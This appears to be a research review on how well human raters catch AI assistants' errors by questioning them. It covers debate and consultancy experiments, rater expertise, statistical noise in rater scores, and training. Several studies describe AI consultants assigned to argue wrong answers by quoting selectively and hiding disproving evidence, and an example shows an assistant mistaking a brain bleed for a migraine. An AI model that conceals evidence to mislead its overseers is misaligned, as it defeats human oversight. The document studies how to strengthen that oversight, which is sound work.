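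Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI judged correctly, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters on sentences it judged incorrectly. People agree more with the AI in both cases when they raise their threshold for rejecting its answers. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and correctly marked these sentences as uncertain.

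Jain and colleagues also showed one group two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This didn't help raters when the AI was right or harm them when it was wrong. The text was twice as long as in any other version, and raters may have ignored it.

The quotations were most useful when Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotations on the rest. This method was correct on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

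By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were alone.

These results suggest that a rater who can ask questions should request sources and quotations before asking for a verdict. Bowman and colleagues' participants had reached a similar conclusion and asked for facts first. However, Jain and colleagues chose what each group saw, while a rater in a conversation would have to choose what to request.

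### Raters who begin with doubts

Raters also differ in their prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. "Sceptical" here refers to their views on COVID-19, not to distrust of AI.

Raters judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still misjudge that claim. Sessions were either consultancies or debates. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the arguments in both, and raters could ask questions.

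The keep and catch rates in the table follow from Rahman and colleagues' counts of right and wrong judgements.

| | Mainstream raters | Sceptical raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before consultancy | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 56% | 64% |
| Keep rate in consultancy | 86% | 82% |
| Catch rate in consultancy | 29% | 47% |
| Accuracy before debate | 64% | 62% |
| Accuracy after debate | 71% | 69% |

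In consultancy, the sceptical raters kept slightly fewer right answers than the mainstream raters but caught many more wrong ones. If they had simply doubted more readily, they would have lost more right answers than that. The same bell-curve estimate as before puts the gap at about 0.8 for the sceptical raters and 0.5 for the mainstream raters, which suggests the sceptical raters were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated judgements by the same people, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. With 34 people in each group, the difference may not replicate.

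Neither group did well enough to improve on a good assistant. At these rates, mainstream raters would do better by always deferring to any assistant that was right more than 67% of the time, and sceptical raters by deferring to any that was right more than 72% of the time. However, both groups might have used a more reliable assistant differently.

The main danger in consultancy was that raters would abandon a right answer. When a rater began with the right answer and GPT-4o, as the consultant, argued against it, the rater gave it up after questioning GPT-4o about half the time. Mainstream raters did so in 60% of these cases.

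Across both groups, raters were right 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy. Debate's advantage was clear for mainstream raters but could have been due to chance for sceptical ones. Debate helped mostly by keeping raters from abandoning right answers. Among raters with little confidence in their first answer, 41% of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate. Of those who started out wrong, 54% corrected their answer after consultancy and 62% after debate, a difference that could have been due to chance.

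## Familiarity with the subject

*To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) describes a research seminar on computing for beginners in which the beginners asked few questions and more expert programmers ended up dominating the discussion. Miyake and Norman thought the beginners did not know enough to form a question or use the reply. Experts also ask little when they hear basic material, because it leaves no gaps for them to fill. People are therefore likely to ask the most when the material is new to them but not far beyond what they know.

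Miyake and Norman tested this with 60 students who had little or no knowledge of computers. Half first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a text editor. Everyone then read an easy or hard version of a manual for a different editor and asked their questions aloud. The experimenter never answered, so everyone with the same manual had the same information. The table shows how many things the average student asked about.

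| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained students | 5.9 | 15.3 |

Untrained students asked far more questions than trained ones with the easy manual, and slightly fewer with the hard manual. The difference on the hard manual could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when Miyake and Norman adjusted for how many questions each student had asked while learning a board game earlier. Untrained students with the hard manual seemed to be trying, because they turned back to earlier pages about twice as often as those with the easy one. Miyake and Norman concluded that the untrained students with the hard manual didn't know what to ask.

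A rater has an advantage over these students because each of the assistant's replies can give her a term or fact to use in her next question. But she still has to recognise which part of the reply is worth following up.

### One headache and three raters

Suppose a woman has a severe headache that reached full strength within a minute. Her neck is stiff and light hurts her eyes. The rater must decide whether she should rest at home or go to hospital at once. The right answer is hospital, because she may be bleeding around the brain. The assistant says it sounds like a migraine and recommends lying down in a dark room.

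A rater with no medical knowledge might ask why a dark room would help. The assistant might reply that migraines make people sensitive to light, which is true and fits the case. She might then ask whether stress could be the cause, and learn that stress can trigger migraines. Neither reply could have exposed the mistake. A better question, which also requires no medical knowledge, is what else causes headaches like this. The reply might mention bleeding, but if it adds that bleeding is rare, she won't know which detail of the case should worry her.

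Another rater gets migraines, which build up over about an hour. She doesn't know what a sudden headache means, but the speed of this one strikes her as odd. She asks how quickly a migraine usually reaches its worst, and the assistant says it takes minutes to hours. That matches her experience and conflicts with the case, so she asks which headaches reach full strength within a minute. The assistant names bleeding around the brain and says it needs emergency care, which contradicts its earlier advice.

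Because she was familiar with the subject, she noticed which detail the assistant had failed to explain and could check one of its replies. But the same experience could have misled her if she had recognised the sensitivity to light and become more confident that this was a migraine.

An emergency doctor would reject the advice before asking anything, because she already knows that a sudden, severe headache needs urgent investigation. She could ask the same questions as the second rater, but the replies would probably not change her decision. Her correct judgement would therefore not be evidence of questioning skill. A developer who had such a doctor for every question would not need the assistant.

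Experts can also help lay people ask better questions. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman and Ruparel (2025) interviewed 26 experts about the questions they get from non-experts and found the three strategies in the title. A doctor who heard the question about dark rooms might reframe it by asking how fast the headache came on. An assistant could do this too, but one that has mistaken a bleed for a migraine may mislead the rater further.

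### Lay people with medical assistants

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on lay people questioning an assistant. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, imagined having medical problems such as a persistent headache. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

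Some participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

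Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the information was lost. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| | Full scenario, no user | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss came from what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

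Users then lost about half or more of the relevant suggestions the models did make. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

These people were seeking advice, not rating outputs. A patient knows things that the assistant doesn't, but a rater can usually paste in the whole case, which would remove much of the first loss. Raters would still have difficulty recognising a good suggestion, and they would still have some of the habits that Bean and colleagues noticed, such as asking closed questions like "Could this be related to stress?" or trusting a model because it "seemed pretty confident".

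The models also made mistakes that a lay user could not easily spot. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got the advice in the example above, to lie down in a dark room. Still, some users without medical training steered a conversation away from an error.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. But the instruction couldn't remove the model's medical training, which may have helped it choose which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to accept.

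### Facts with known answers

One of Bean and colleagues' participants seems to have held back information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. A rater could do the same with the headache case. She leaves out the stiff neck, and if the assistant suggests bleeding around the brain, she asks what other symptoms that would cause. If it mentions a stiff neck, the suggestion gains some support. She needs no medical knowledge to check this, because the stiff neck is already in the case description. But she should also ask what symptoms the rival explanations would cause, since some symptoms, such as sensitivity to light, fit both a migraine and a bleed.

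Experts can ask many more questions whose answers they already know. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists deliberately tested an AI system while questioning it about research papers. One tested whether its information came from the main text or the figures, and checked the paper to see whether it had referred to the right sections.

A correct reply to a test question may reassure a rater too much. Suppose the assistant is right about 75% of cases, and it gets a related fact wrong 5% of the time when it is right about the case and 20% of the time when it is wrong about the case. Getting the fact wrong lowers the chance that it is right about the case to 43%, but getting the fact right raises that chance only to 78%, because an assistant that is wrong about the case still gets the fact right 80% of the time. The second rater's question about how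 migraines develop was a weak test of the assistant's reliability for this reason, but it was useful because the answer conflicted with the case.

### Experts and novices with the same assistant

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, had people take a timed exam about business software with the help of an AI assistant based largely on GPT-4o. They recruited 16 users of the software but analysed only 13, because three experts answered everything without the assistant. Scores are for exam questions on which people used the standard version of the assistant. Counts of the questions people asked the assistant also include those put to a version adapted to the user's expertise.

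| | Novices (5) | Intermediates (4) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked per person | 17.6 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Exam score | 49% | 56% | 68% |

Novices asked the most, which seems to conflict with Miyake and Norman's result for hard material. But novices often copied the exam questions word for word, despite instructions not to, and copying a question doesn't require understanding it. Li and colleagues suspect that novices didn't know how to break the problem down. Experts mostly used the assistant to check what they already thought, and they were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements.

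The scores come from 13 people, so they are only suggestive. The lower two groups switched order when the assistant adapted its replies, with novices scoring 56%, intermediates 51% and experts 74%. The experts may also have scored higher because of what they already knew.

Copying also makes it hard to judge people's knowledge from their questions. An AI classifier rated the novices' questions as more expert than the experts' because the novices had borrowed the exam's technical wording. This is a reason to be cautious about *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which used a similar method to label 63.9% of users in a large set of conversations as novices. Asking people to rate their own knowledge may work better. In *ExPerT* (2026), people who called themselves proficient or expert in chemistry averaged 7.3 out of 9 on a quiz, compared with 5.1 for self-described novices.

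*Comparing AI-Assisted Problem-Solving Ability With Internet Search Engine and e-Books* (Naeem, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 50 medical students who had completed a year of pharmacology and 50 who had not started it. Each student answered four sets of 20 questions, using a different source for each set.

| | No pharmacology | A year of pharmacology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 6.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
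| E-book | 5.8 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | 10.8 | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 |

The untrained students did better with ChatGPT than the trained ones did with Google. With ChatGPT, the gap between the groups fell by more than half but did not close. Naeem did not have ChatGPT answer the questions alone, so we don't know whether either group matched or improved on ChatGPT's own answers.

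Prior knowledge may also determine whether an assistant helps. In *Redistributing Epistemic Labor*, medical and social science students investigated the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen. The medical students justified their conclusions better with ChatGPT-4 than with Google, while the social science students justified theirs better with Google. The two groups probably differed in other ways besides medical knowledge, such as how their courses had taught them to weigh evidence.

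These comparisons don't show whether experts ask better questions or only read the replies better. *ALFA* (2025) examined only the questions, using a Reddit forum where people describe medical problems. An AI judge preferred questions from verified medical experts to AI-written ones 50.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for questions from other people. But the researchers took this gap as evidence that the judge was accurate, so it can't also be independent evidence that experts ask better questions. The questions were also meant for patients, who weren't defending a wrong answer.

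The effect of expertise is also hard to interpret. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert looked for factual errors in 70 ChatGPT answers about medication. The beginner reported errors in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also reported the most errors in answers written by doctors, so the expert may have known more or just been stricter. The evaluators agreed poorly about which answers contained errors, and there was no answer key to show who was right.

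### Is familiarity all there is?

Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants caught GPT-3.5's errors by finding contradictions or combining its replies, though few of them can have known much about surgery or Lojban. This suggests that questioning skill is more than subject knowledge, since otherwise people who knew nothing about a question would catch wrong answers only by luck. General knowledge may still have helped the participants notice that something was wrong.

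Bowman and colleagues' raters also made gains on unfamiliar stories. These gains are clearer evidence that raters can improve without knowing the subject than their gains on exam questions, some of which they could answer from their own knowledge. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, self-reported experience with the subject had no detectable effect on accuracy. This doesn't rule out a benefit, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with few truly knowledgeable people.

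To separate the effect of subject knowledge on asking questions from its effect on judging answers, experts and novices could each question an assistant about the same cases, and new experts and novices could then judge every transcript. If novice judges did much better with the experts' transcripts, that would mean subject knowledge improves the questions. Experts would be no better at asking if only the judge's knowledge mattered. Comparing questioners who scored equally on a test of the subject would then show how much questioning skill varies apart from subject knowledge.

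### When the assistant knows what the rater knows

Subject knowledge raises a rater's accuracy only when she knows something the assistant got wrong. Suppose she overrules the assistant only when she is sure of the answer, and is always right when she does. She then keeps all of the assistant's right answers, and her catch rate is the share of its errors that she can correct. The table shows her accuracy with two assistants.

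| Share of the assistant's errors she can correct | Assistant right 75% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| 60% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

When the assistant is right 75% of the time, an expert who can correct 60% of its errors is 12.5 percentage points more accurate than a novice who can correct 10%. When the assistant is right 95% of the time, her advantage is 2.5 points. It will probably shrink further, because a better assistant is likely to have learned the subject's common facts first, which leaves errors that are harder to correct. If she can correct only 30% of those and the novice still corrects 10%, her advantage is one point. Her test questions also become less useful, because the assistant answers nearly all of them correctly even when it is wrong about the case.

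An expert may still be worth having when errors are rare but dangerous. If she corrects 60% of them, she catches six times as many as the novice, even if their overall accuracy is almost the same.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, expects human expertise to stay useful as models improve. He cites a conversation in which the mathematician Terence Tao asked a model specific questions, such as whether a certain method would work in a certain place. Goedecke says he couldn't ask such questions about Tao's problem, but he could about the systems he looks after at GitHub. He argues that for many tasks the hard part is telling the model exactly what one wants. His argument applies less to a rater, who has to find out whether an answer is true and may have no clear idea of the right one. But knowledge like Goedecke's of his own systems seems a more lasting advantage, because a model can't have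 learned facts about a particular workplace or patient that nobody has written down.

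## How much raters differ

A rater who knows the subject has an advantage, but raters may also differ when none of them knows anything about it. Two experiments tested this with questions about science fiction stories. People or AI systems with the full story made arguments to judges who had not read it. Differences between judges therefore had to come from something other than knowledge of the story, such as how carefully they read, how readily they trusted an argument, or what they asked.

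### A test with 21 judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger experiment. The researchers recruited 30 people through a crowdworking platform that had vetted them for reasoning skill. For a week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. They then answered 24 harder questions without feedback. Based on this second set, the researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other recruits and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor, which left 21 judges.

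Filtering by agreement doesn't require an answer key, which a developer may not have when an AI system knows more than the people checking it. Khan and colleagues later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy gave much the same order. This supports the method less than it seems to, because both rankings apparently came from the same 24 answers. When the majority answer is correct, a lucky guess raises both scores. If the AI fools most raters on a question, filtering by agreement penalizes the few who got it right.

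In the main test, the judges worked through the same 47 questions, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote all the arguments. It drafted 16 versions of each, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A program marked which quotations in the arguments appeared in the story. Sessions lasted three rounds, and judges never learned whether they had been right. They made 953 judgements across two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy.

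| | Who argued | Who could ask questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two AIs | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | Two AIs | The judge | 88% |
| Static consultancy | One AI | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% (both consultancies combined) |
| Interactive consultancy | One AI | The judge | 78% (both consultancies combined) |

On a separate batch of questions, people who saw no arguments at all were right 60% of the time.

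Letting judges ask questions did not make debates more accurate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. But judges could ask questions only after the first and second rounds. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. That debater had failed to address a judge's question in only 5%, although this figure includes static debates, in which judges could not ask questions.

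The two kinds of consultancy allow a comparison between human and AI questioners. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge read the finished conversation. In interactive consultancy, the judge asked the questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions. People's own questions may have helped a little, because debate's lead over consultancy was statistically weaker in the interactive version (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.001), while debate accuracy was the same in both.

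### Evidence that questions failed to bring out

Khan and colleagues also read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong judgement. In 74% of the consultancy failures, the judge's questions did not bring out the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. This was by far the most common problem in consultancy. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have disproved it. If the questions turned up nothing, the judge could not tell a consultant who was hiding evidence from an honest one.

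The judge had believed the consultant without any plausible evidence in only 14% of the failures, so simple gullibility was much rarer. However, the 74% figure covers both kinds of consultancy. In the static ones, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, so the human judge had no chance to ask better ones.

AI judges, at least, become less accurate as consultants become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found this using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and varying the consultants' persuasiveness, mainly by changing how many drafts they could choose from. Accuracy fell because choosing among drafts helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, which left more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods. In debate, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judge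 more accurate.

A smaller test with human judges fits this pattern. Two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, were much less persuasive consultants than GPT-4-Turbo. A rater's score against one consultant may therefore be a poor predictor of how she would do against a stronger one.

AI judges in consultancy became more accurate as Khan and colleagues increased the number of rounds of questioning up to six. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less convincing over the rounds, so some of the change was general scepticism, but because accuracy rose overall, the dishonest consultants' persuasiveness must have fallen further.

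### Judges who chose when to stop

Michael and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2023 with 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal reasoning. In some sessions people made the arguments, and in others GPT-4 did. Judges could ask questions in every session. After each round they stated how likely each answer was, then decided whether to continue, which would slightly reduce their score.

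| | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

When people made the arguments, judges did better in debate than in consultancy, although the difference was only just significant. With GPT-4, there was no clear difference. The comparison is also harder to interpret because Michael and colleagues added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, and the mix of judges changed over time.

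Judges sometimes stopped too soon. In 25% of the human debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Together, these two groups make up only about eight debates. In consultancy, the corresponding figures were 8% and 4%.

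The scoring gave judges a reason to continue. Each extra round deducted 0.05 points, which a judge who was 90% confident would have regained if the round raised her confidence to 92%. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also considered their own time and effort, which the score left out. If so, some differences between raters come from how long they are willing to keep asking rather than how well they ask. Requiring another round after the first one, or after any change of mind, would prevent judges from stopping too early at those points.

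### How much of the difference is luck?

Raters' scores would differ even if they were all equally good, because some would be luckier than others. If raters have an average accuracy of *p* and each answers *n* questions, then:

variance of scores = variance of true accuracy + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

The last term is luck. If every rater answers 47 questions with an 80% chance of getting each one right, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, or slightly less if they all get the same questions. In a group of 21, the highest score would be roughly 20 points above the lowest.

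If raters' true accuracy instead varied with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, about two thirds of raters would be between 75% and 85%. The table shows how much luck would add to the spread in their scores, and how closely scores on one test would predict scores on another of the same length.

| Questions per rater | Standard deviation from luck | Correlation between two tests |
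|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 0.06 |
| 12 | 11.5 points | 0.16 |
| 47 | 5.8 points | 0.42 |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 0.80 |

If each test had 12 questions per rater, the best rater on one test would often get an ordinary score on the next. Most experiments on questioning used too few questions per rater to rank raters reliably, and Recchia and colleagues' first experiment used only four.

Khan and colleagues found that judges varied less in debate than in consultancy. If true, this would be an important advantage of debate, since a developer would depend less on finding skilled judges. But judges were also more accurate in debate, and luck spreads scores less as accuracy rises towards 100%, so some of the difference would appear even among equally skilled judges.

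Each judge saw each question in only one of the four formats, so each judge had 11 or 12 sessions per format. Khan and colleagues combined the static and interactive versions when they compared judges, so each judge's scores rest on about 23 debates and 23 consultancies. With that many sessions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.8 points in debate scores at 88% accuracy, and about 8.6 points in consultancy scores at 78%.

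Khan and colleagues trace the extra variation to consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Judges' accuracy varied widely with these consultants, but with honest ones it varied about as little as in debate. Luck could also produce this pattern, because each judge met only about 11 dishonest consultants. If judges were all right 66% of the time with dishonest consultants and 90% with honest ones (invented figures that average 78%), luck alone would spread their scores by 14 points with dishonest consultants and 9 with honest ones.

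Consultants were randomly assigned an answer to defend, which adds more noise because some judges met more dishonest consultants than others. Khan and colleagues chose random assignment because, if exactly half of the consultants had been dishonest, a judge who had agreed with the first several could have guessed that she should disagree with the rest. They give honest and dishonest sessions equal weight in each judge's score, which removes the bias but not the noise. With the same invented figures, a judge who met 16 honest consultants and 7 dishonest ones would have a consultancy score with a spread of 9.7 points from luck. Khan and colleagues warn that the imbalance makes it hard to compare judges' skill in consultancy.

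So the narrower spread in debate is not enough to show that debate makes skill matter less. The judges may have differed by more than chance, but Khan and colleagues do not report testing this. They also removed nine of the 30 recruits beforehand, which probably narrowed the real differences between judges in every format.

Combining judges' answers is one way to reduce the effect of luck. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers to the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would have this effect if different judges made different mistakes. But the AI wrote new arguments for every session, even on the same question, so pooling may instead have made up for sessions in which the AI argued badly. Khan and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributed.

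### Signs of real differences between judges

In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and the top half of judges were right at least 90% of the time. Luck could explain much of this. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate and judged ten debates, about half would score 90% or more. The perfect records are harder to explain by luck. If the two best judges each saw 18 debates, a judge with an 84% chance would get them all right about 4% of the time. One such record among 19 judges would be unsurprising, and two are weak evidence of skill.

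A better test is a statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to all 413 sessions. It allows for luck and estimates how much judges differ in general and how much more they differ in each setting. The table converts these estimates into accuracies, assuming that the general and setting-specific differences are independent. "Weaker" and "stronger" judges are one standard deviation below and above average.

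| | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

In consultancy with GPT-4, the weaker judge does little better than guessing and the stronger one is almost always right. This supports the idea that consultancy depends more on the judge's skill than debate does. Accuracy closer to 50% can't explain this gap, because the average judge does as well here as in human debate, and the statistical model already allows for luck. But the estimate rests on only 76 sessions, an average of four per judge if all 19 took part, so the true gap could be much smaller.

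Judges who knew certain questioning techniques may have caught GPT-4 easily while others struggled. Michael and colleagues held regular meetings to discuss sessions that had gone wrong, and collected techniques from them. One was to ask an AI to summarize the whole story, because an AI defending a wrong answer might give something away. Another was to request a particular format, such as a bulleted list, to get more information into each reply.

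The advice for questioning human consultants took more work to follow. Judges learned to ask the consultant to extend specific quotations, by line number, and to ask about parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. They also explained how they thought the other answer could be right, so that the consultant had to look for evidence against their theory. Asking directly for evidence on the other side was less reliable, because a dishonest consultant could reply that there was none. Differences in how well judges used these methods would be differences in questioning skill, but Michael and colleagues did not measure how often each judge used them.

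### Differences that have little to do with questioning

Some of the largest differences between raters appeared before they asked the assistant anything. On the MMLU exam questions, the participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from the group scored 84% without the assistant, while the other four averaged 57%. On the QuALITY stories, the figures were 89% and 49%.

Each participant answered 100 questions alone, so luck would give a standard deviation of about five points, too little to explain these gaps of 27 and 40 points. But they reflect knowledge of exam subjects in one case and probably fast, accurate reading in the other, not skill at questioning.

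The exclusions also show how much one person can change a small group's results. With all five participants included, the average unaided score would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The MMLU average would then have been higher than the assistant's own score of 57.2%.

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the question mattered more than the person answering it. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, so the variance between questions was more than eight times as large. Nobody questioned an assistant in this experiment, so it measures how well people check a written answer.

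Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found a similar gap between cases. They asked 369 people to each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest of the four stories to 29% on the hardest; guessing would have scored 50%. People were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when that debater spoke second (41%).

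People's self-reports were much less useful for predicting accuracy. Liu and colleagues asked about experience judging debates, experience taking part in them, and familiarity with detective stories, and none of these was associated with higher accuracy. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not, but the difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons. Confidence was no more useful, since people who rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Choosing raters for their experience or confidence would not have improved accuracy in this task.

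In many of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case with extra words or using needless jargon. Overall, the tricks moved people's choices 8.6 points towards the side that used them. People who correctly identified that side chose it less often than others did (48% of the time compared with 63%), but they were only about as accurate at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). The side that was right sometimes used tricks too, so distrusting whoever used them often meant rejecting a true accusation.

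The study can't show whether some people are consistently better judges than others, because each person judged only one debate. Someone who failed on the hardest story might have succeeded on the other three. The judges also couldn't ask questions, so the study didn't measure how well they would have done so.

### Looking for differences in questioning itself

A few experiments come closer to measuring how much raters differ in questioning. Riedl and Weidmann studied how well people solve problems with an AI, but their measure combines asking questions with prompting and judging replies. Khan et al. and Michael et al. ran interactive sessions that have the same limitation, because they scored only the judge's final decision.

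Levine and colleagues' interviews with suspected cheats separated questioning from judging, but the five federal agents made only two wrong judgements about cheating in total, so their accuracy barely distinguishes one agent from another.

Recchia and colleagues' imitation test compared far more questioners, but luck alone could explain the best one's result. If imitating a participant made no difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy, its 192 scores, each based on 72 questions, could still vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to five points. A standard deviation of less than four points would be enough to produce the best participant's gain of 9.9 points.

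To find out whether questioning skill is stable, researchers could have each rater question an assistant about many cases and give the transcripts to a fixed panel of judges. They could then check whether the raters whose transcripts worked best on half of the cases also did best on the other half. Having several judges read each transcript would reduce the luck in the judging, but not the luck in the conversation, where the same question may get a revealing reply for one rater and an unhelpful one for another. Only more conversations per rater would reduce that, probably far more than the dozen or so that each judge had in Khan and colleagues' interactive consultancies.

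## Training raters to ask better questions

A developer who can't easily tell which raters question well might instead try to improve all of them. One way is to give raters written advice on which techniques to use. Another is to have them practise and tell them after each case whether they judged it correctly, so that they can work out what helps. The developer can also supply questions, since Rothe and colleagues found that people are much better at recognising good questions than at inventing them. Finally, the assistant can ask the rater questions to make her notice something she hasn't considered.

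Advice and practice should give a rater a skill she can use on new subjects. Supplied questions and prompts from an assistant may help her only while they are on the screen. That may be enough if the developer can always provide them, but then their quality matters as much as her own questioning skill.

### Written advice and practice with feedback

The participants who scored below GPT-3.5 in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues had all received written advice. They spent about 18 minutes on a tutorial, and the researchers replaced anyone who failed more than three of its comprehension questions, so misunderstanding the advice is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment had no comparison group without the advice, so participants might have done even worse without it.

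Evidence that practice with feedback helps is similarly thin. Bowman and colleagues' raters saw the correct answer after every question and gained an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Khan and colleagues' recruits practised with feedback for a week, but the researchers then removed the weakest, so the later scores reflect selection as well as practice.

Learning the correct answer teaches raters little about which questions work. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and a rater asks it a useless question and then accepts its answer. Three times out of four she will learn that she was right, and may conclude that her question helped. When she learns that she was wrong, she still doesn't know what she should have asked. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had better feedback because they met to discuss the sessions that had gone wrong, but the study had no comparison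 group of judges who didn't meet.

### Research with supplied questions

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave some raters a list of questions to investigate. The raters used a search engine to investigate them instead of asking the AI, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about questioning an assistant.

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had completed a small version of the task and seemed committed to it. Over several weeks, each freelancer worked through 48 two-option questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions and added irrelevant details to stop people finding the answers directly. Experts checked that each question still had a clear answer.

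For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their research on video, and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

About half of the participants also received six questions for each case. GPT-4 wrote these too, after the researchers showed it the answer and asked what would help someone check whether the argument was accurate. Each question came with a priority and a short reason for it.

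The table shows how accurate participants were after their research. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the supplied questions had no effect.

| | With supplied questions | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-4, even with 16 hours of research per person (20 minutes on each of 48 questions).

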